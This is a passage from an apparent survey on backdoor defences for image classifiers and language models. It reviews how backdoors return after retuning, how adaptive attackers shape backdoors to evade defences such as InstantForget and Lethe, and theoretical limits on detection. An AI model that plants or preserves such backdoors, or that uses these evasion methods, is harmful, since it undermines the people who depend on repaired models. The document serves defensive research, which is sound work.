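A test on four attacks suggests that BI-BAU's resistance to retuning comes mostly from the terms that target the backdoor. After retuning, the average ASR was 65.67% with basic adversarial training alone. Adding only the terms that preserve accuracy raised it to 74.62%, while adding only the backdoor terms lowered it to 6.82%. Using all the terms lowered it to 5.50% and gave over three points more ACC than the backdoor terms alone.

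BI-BAU depends heavily on its reference data. In the image-classification tests, the defender had 5% of the clean training data, with correct labels, and used these images to build the substitutes, maintain accuracy and estimate which weights the clean task needs. Mismatched images could distort all three, and Wei and colleagues identify this dependence on adequate reference data as a general limit of backdoor removal. A test on CLIP is more encouraging. The backdoor had been planted with ImageNet photographs and the defender used 50,000 captioned web images, yet BI-BAU kept the ASR low even after retuning.

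The researchers also changed the method's settings for the harder attacks. They set the number that balances clean features against backdoor features to 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the two evasive attacks. A defender who does not know the attack cannot choose the value this way, so would probably get worse results.

### Looking for the backdoor inside the model

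Measuring what remains inside the network would avoid retuning. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) propose such a measure, the Backdoor Existence Coefficient (BEC), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They select the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model and compare how these neurons respond to triggered images in the repaired, backdoored and clean models. The scale runs from 0 for the clean model to 1 for the backdoored one. They argue that many repaired models are closer to the backdoored model than their low ASR suggests.

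Zhu and colleagues report a rescaled BEC on which a clean model scores 0.12 and a backdoored one 0.88. They take BI-BAU's low scores as further evidence that it removes backdoors completely. Their figures, averaged over the seven attacks for which they give both measures, suggest a different conclusion about the BEC.

| Method | Mean rescaled BEC | Mean ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang's pruning | 0.48 | 44% |
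| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 71% |
| SAU | 0.12 | 80% |
| BI-BAU | 0.11 | 10% |

SAU and BI-BAU have similarly low BEC, but SAU's backdoors returned after retuning. Pruning has a much higher BEC than SAU, yet the pruned models relearned less of the backdoor. A low BEC therefore cannot replace the retuning test, perhaps because BEC compares activations after the repair and does not measure how easily the weights can change.

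*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Most of the main directions of change nearly coincided, but one differed by more than 70 degrees, and removing it reduced the ASR to zero. Four existing defences, including plain fine-tuning and pruning, left at least 93% of the weight change along such directions in place. The paper's own method left at most 17%, but this measure favours it because it deletes exactly these directions. Keeping only these directions gave a low ASR, so they are a necessary part of the backdoor but not the whole of it.

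### Whether relearning matters in practice

An attacker who can retrain a model does not need an old backdoor, because they can plant a new one even in a perfectly clean model, with any trigger and as many poisoned samples as they like. Retuning therefore adds little as a description of an attack. A defender also could not use retuning as a test without knowing the trigger.

The objection is right about such an attacker, but the test is still valid as a measurement. Training on five images restored the BadNets backdoor to a 100% attack success rate, while the same training gave a never-poisoned model a rate of only 0.20%. The difference must come from what the repair left in the repaired model.

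What remains of a backdoor also matters when somebody else retrains the model, as when a company downloads a repaired model and fine-tunes it for its own task. Yang and colleagues note that users of vision-language models often outsource this step or use data from untrusted sources. An attacker then needs no access to the weights, only a few triggered samples in the new data, such as five in 1,000, which would have had no effect on a clean model. Triggered samples may not be necessary, since fine-tuning on clean images alone revived the backdoor in Hsieh and colleagues' VGG16 model.

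The size of this extra risk is less certain. Ten BadNets images would have begun to affect the clean model too, so in that test the old backdoor may have reduced the number of samples the attacker needed by only a few. Suppression may be enough if the defender will deploy the model unchanged, but if others will train it further, a low ASR right after the repair is not a sufficient reason to release it.

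## Attackers who design the backdoor around the defence

Retuning can bring a backdoor back after a repair. An attacker who expects a particular repair can also prepare for it while planting the backdoor. Most tests so far used attacks that were not designed against the defence being tested, so they do not measure this risk.

### What an adaptive attacker knows and controls

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. How much they can do depends on their access to four things:

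- The training data. An attacker who can only add or alter samples still chooses the trigger, the target class and the number of poisoned samples.
- The training process. An attacker who trains the model for a customer can also shape its weights and internal features directly.
- The defence algorithm. The attacker may know only that the defender will search for a trigger, or may know the exact method and its settings, such as the size limit C in I-BAU.
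- The reference data. The attacker may know where the defender's clean samples come from. An attacker who can also poison even a few of them gains far more, as the tests in *Meta-Sift* showed.

Abad and colleagues call an attacker with full access to the model, data and training "white-box". A "black-box" attacker might only put stickers on real stop signs and hope that someone photographs the signs for a training set. Access alone does not make an attacker adaptive. The BadNets attacker trains the whole network, but the attack dates from 2017 and the first defences from 2018, so BadNets cannot have been designed around them.

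Let ASR(a, D) be the attack success rate that remains after defence D repairs a model with backdoor a. A test on fixed attacks measures this for a few values of a. An adaptive attacker can choose the best one available:

max over a in A of ASR(a, D),

where A contains every attack within the attacker's reach. The fixed test gives only a lower bound on this maximum. Suppose a defence completely removes 99 of 100 possible backdoors and leaves the last one intact. Its average ASR is 1%, but an attacker who knows the defence can plant the last one and succeed every time.

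### Assumptions that an attacker can break

The case for trusting a repaired model depends on the search covering the real trigger. For I-BAU, the trigger's norm must not exceed C, which Zeng and colleagues set to 10 on CIFAR-10. A faint pattern that changes each of an image's 3,072 colour values by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a norm of about 11, which is over this limit. The defender can't raise C indefinitely, because a pattern with a norm of 55 can turn a black image white, and no model can learn to ignore a change that removes everything in the picture.

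A trigger within the limit may still be hard to find. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) report that backdoors built to resist trigger search defeated Neural Cleanse and several similar methods. Unlearning that depends on these methods should therefore be much less effective against such backdoors. Methods that work differently have their own assumptions. ProtoPurify needs the new backdoor to resemble known ones. Zhu and colleagues tested BI-BAU against two evasive attacks, but they changed one of its settings for those attacks.

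Other defences rely on triggered samples having different internal features from clean ones. InstantForget flags inputs with unusual features and replaces those features with the average for clean samples outside the target class. Yu tested it against an attacker who controls training and adds a penalty that keeps triggered features close to the centre of the clean ones. The table compares the averages over the same four triggers on CIFAR-10.

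| Measure | Ordinary backdoors | Adaptive backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs flagged | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| ASR with InstantForget | 7.1% | 99.6% |
| ACC | 89.2% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy on the target class | 84.7% | 97.2% |

The defence failed completely even though InstantForget flagged more of the triggered inputs than before. In the method's standard setting, all flagged inputs get the same label. If this were any label other than the attacker's, the ASR could not exceed 3.1%, the share of triggered inputs that went unflagged. The model must therefore assign the supposedly neutral average to the target class. The high accuracy on that class fits this explanation, because clean target-class images flagged by mistake now keep their correct label.

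The penalty probably caused this by moving the target class's region towards the centre of the clean features, where the average lies. As a result, the defence itself gives the attacker's label to the roughly 10% of clean inputs that it wrongly flags. A defender could catch this failure before deployment by passing the average through the model's final layer and checking the resulting label. Yu similarly suggests checking how far the reset moves flagged features from the target class.

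### Why every defence needs an assumption

A defence that assumed nothing about the trigger would give the attacker nothing to break. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that such a defence is impossible. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. The attacker can use any pattern as the trigger, including an ordinary object.
2. Natural datasets already contain rare features that strongly affect a model's predictions.
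3. The defender assumes nothing about how the clean data are distributed. For photographs, researchers have almost no formal description of this distribution.

Suppose a training set contains many pictures of cats in hats. An attacker may have added the hats, or the cats may really have worn them. The training set could be identical in both cases, so a detector that uses only this set must give the same result for both and will be wrong in one.

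Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated the first premise by pasting computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet without changing any labels. Adding a hat to pictures of other things made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". For the second premise, they found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on unmodified ImageNet predict "tennis ball". They also cite an earlier finding that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.

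The third premise is the easiest to reject. A defender may reasonably assume that yellow squares have nothing to do with speed limits, and many defences work because such assumptions hold for common attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this and examine where the assumptions fail. Some defences assume that training on poisoned samples does not help the model classify clean ones, but this can be false when an attack keeps the correct labels. Others can guarantee safety if features shared by many samples are enough for good accuracy, but accuracy on real datasets also depends on rare features.

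They propose instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on samples with a given feature when exactly k training samples contain it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more such sample changes the result. To estimate it for a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They argue that if the trigger were not the strongest feature, some other feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's one first. However, an attacker does not need the best possible trigger. A weaker one that works 60% of the time may be good enough, particularly if the defence removes a strong natural feature instead.

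### What clean reference data adds

In the argument about hats, the defender has only the suspect training set. Clean reference data can provide evidence about which features the correct labels depend on. If the reference images include dogs in hats labelled "dog", they conflict with the association between hats and cats, and training on them weakens it.

Clean data are weak evidence about which trigger the attacker chose. Clean pictures without hats are consistent with a hat trigger, a triangle trigger or no trigger. The clean data also do not help with the tennis ball, because they contain the same association.

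Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, give a mathematical version of this limit. Their detector has to decide whether an attacker has replaced some of the N training samples. It receives the whole training set and complete knowledge of the clean distribution, which is worth more than any number of clean samples. The clean and poisoned distributions must differ by a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, where a distance of 0 means they are identical and 1 means they do not overlap. A detector that is wrong with probability at most α in every such case needs

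N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √[(ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α))],

where |X| is the number of different samples that could exist. The number of clean reference samples does not appear in the bound. If |X| is infinite, then for every detector there is a clean distribution and a backdoor against which it does no better than guessing.

The bound is already very high for tiny images. There are 2⁶⁴ possible black-and-white images of 8 × 8 pixels. With β = 0.01 and α = 0.25, the detector needs more than 300 million training samples.

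Suppose clean samples are equally likely to be any of |X| possibilities, and the attacker draws poisoned samples from a secret 1% of those possibilities. Every poisoned sample is also a possible clean sample, so none looks suspicious on its own. Only repeated samples reveal the attack, and these are rare until the number of samples approaches the square root of the size of the secret set.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and the pixels in real photographs are far from evenly distributed. Pichler and colleagues say detection can still work in specific settings. They conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the attacker, stated or not.

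### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 theorem showing that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no defender can detect without breaking standard cryptography. The theorem covers detection, but a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, which the paper compares to washing germs that nobody can see off one's hands.

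One of their examples is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that results wrap around after 99. Suppose P is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and one of them is 37 + 25. The user picks a random number, such as 58, and makes three other calls to P:

- 37 + 58 = 95
- 25 − 58 = 67
- 95 + 67 = 62

The last result is the correct answer to 37 + 25, although the user never gave P that problem. All three calls are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

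The method works because addition has a known structure, so the user can replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar guarantees when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs. They make no assumptions about the suspect model, but they show that secure removal cannot work for every data distribution. Nobody knows a comparable rule for turning a question about one stop sign into questions about random photographs. For image classifiers, the result removes one argument that defence is hopeless, but it does not provide a defence.

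### How often researchers test adaptive attackers

A good test of a defence should include an adaptive attacker, one who tries to break any assumption the defence depends on. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the 183 papers they reviewed considered such an attacker, with a share of about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. They write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers, but this does not fit their own count. The five most popular attacks are also old, with the newest dating from 2021.

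Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences (16 according to their abstract), three datasets and four types of network. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. None of them adapts to the defence, so the experiments test the defences against easier attacks and do not measure adaptive robustness. The table gives CIFAR-100 results for five defences applied after training, averaged over attacks and networks.

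| Defence | No poisoning: ACC | 0.5% poisoned: ACC / ASR | 20% poisoned: ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Attention Distillation | 68.3% | 65.1% / 32.0% | 62.1% / 25.0% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 39.4% / 24.6% | 38.2% / 26.2% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 3.5% / 0.0% | 3.1% / 23.1% |
| Scale-Up | 62.4% | 62.2% / 48.6% | 55.5% / 84.3% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 81.0% / 66.8% | 80.1% / 98.7% |

None of the five defences combines a low attack success rate (ASR) with high accuracy. BadExpert preserves accuracy but stops few attacks. It screens inputs, as Scale-Up does, without changing the model's weights. I-BAU leaves an ASR of about 25% and accuracy of about 40%, even on models without a backdoor. AIBD makes the model almost useless. On ImageNet-1K, both I-BAU and Neural Attention Distillation reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

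The two poisoning ratios are not strictly comparable, because Narcissus poisons only images of the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably underestimates how well some of them work. But a real defender would face the same problem, because they cannot measure the attack success rate to choose better settings.

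### Lethe and its adaptive test

In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested their own defence for language models against an adaptive attacker. They assume the defender has paid an untrusted company to fine-tune a model, but still has the original pre-trained model and some clean training data. To apply Lethe, the defender fine-tunes the original model on 10% of the clean data and merges its weights with those of the suspect model, which dilutes the backdoor. The defender also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

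Most of the reduction in ASR comes from the merging. In one test with Llama 2 on the Emotion dataset, merging alone reduced the ASR from 100% to 12.9%, the definitions alone reduced it only to 98.2%, and the two together reduced it to 3.1%. For the adaptive test, Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows about the merging and adjusts the backdoored weights in advance to counteract it. The table compares this adaptive attack with the original one, which requires several trigger words to appear together.

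| Model | Original attack: ASR before / after Lethe | Adaptive attack: ASR before / after Lethe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9% / 3.6% | 96.4% / 13.1% |
| Llama 2 | 100% / 3.1% | 100% / 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100% / 1.2% | 100% / 10.6% |

Lethe still removed most of the backdoor, but the remaining attack success rate was roughly four to nine times as high as with the original attack. Ordinary classification errors probably explain little of the remaining success rate. Llama 2 had an accuracy of 89.3% on six classes after the adaptive test, so if its errors were spread evenly, they would put only about 2% of triggered texts in the target class.

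On the first Llama model, Lethe reduced the adaptive attack's ASR from 70.7% to 8.6%. Chen and colleagues cite this result as an example of Lethe's robustness but report the starting figure as 99.70%, which is the ASR of the original attack. Even without the defence, the adaptive attack's ASR was 29 points lower than the original's, so this attack is unlikely to be the best that an attacker could do.

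### Why the defenders' own attacks are weak evidence

Chen and colleagues aimed their attack at the most important part of Lethe, so it is a more serious test than many fixed attacks. But they adapted only one attack, on one dataset, and targeted only the merging. An attacker could vary the strength of the adjustment, start from a different backdoor, or also train the model to ignore the added definitions.

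Researchers who test their own defence also have little reason to keep improving an attack once the defence has withstood it. They may have spent months on the defence and a few days on the attack, while a real attacker can keep trying until something works. If they overlooked a weakness when designing the defence, they are also likely to overlook it when designing the attack.

This problem affects only attacks that fail. When a defence's own designers break it, as Yu did with InstantForget, their incentives give no reason to doubt the result. A failed attack rules out only one member of the set A. The failure would be stronger evidence if an independent group had made the attempt, with full knowledge of the defence and enough time to revise the attack after each failure.
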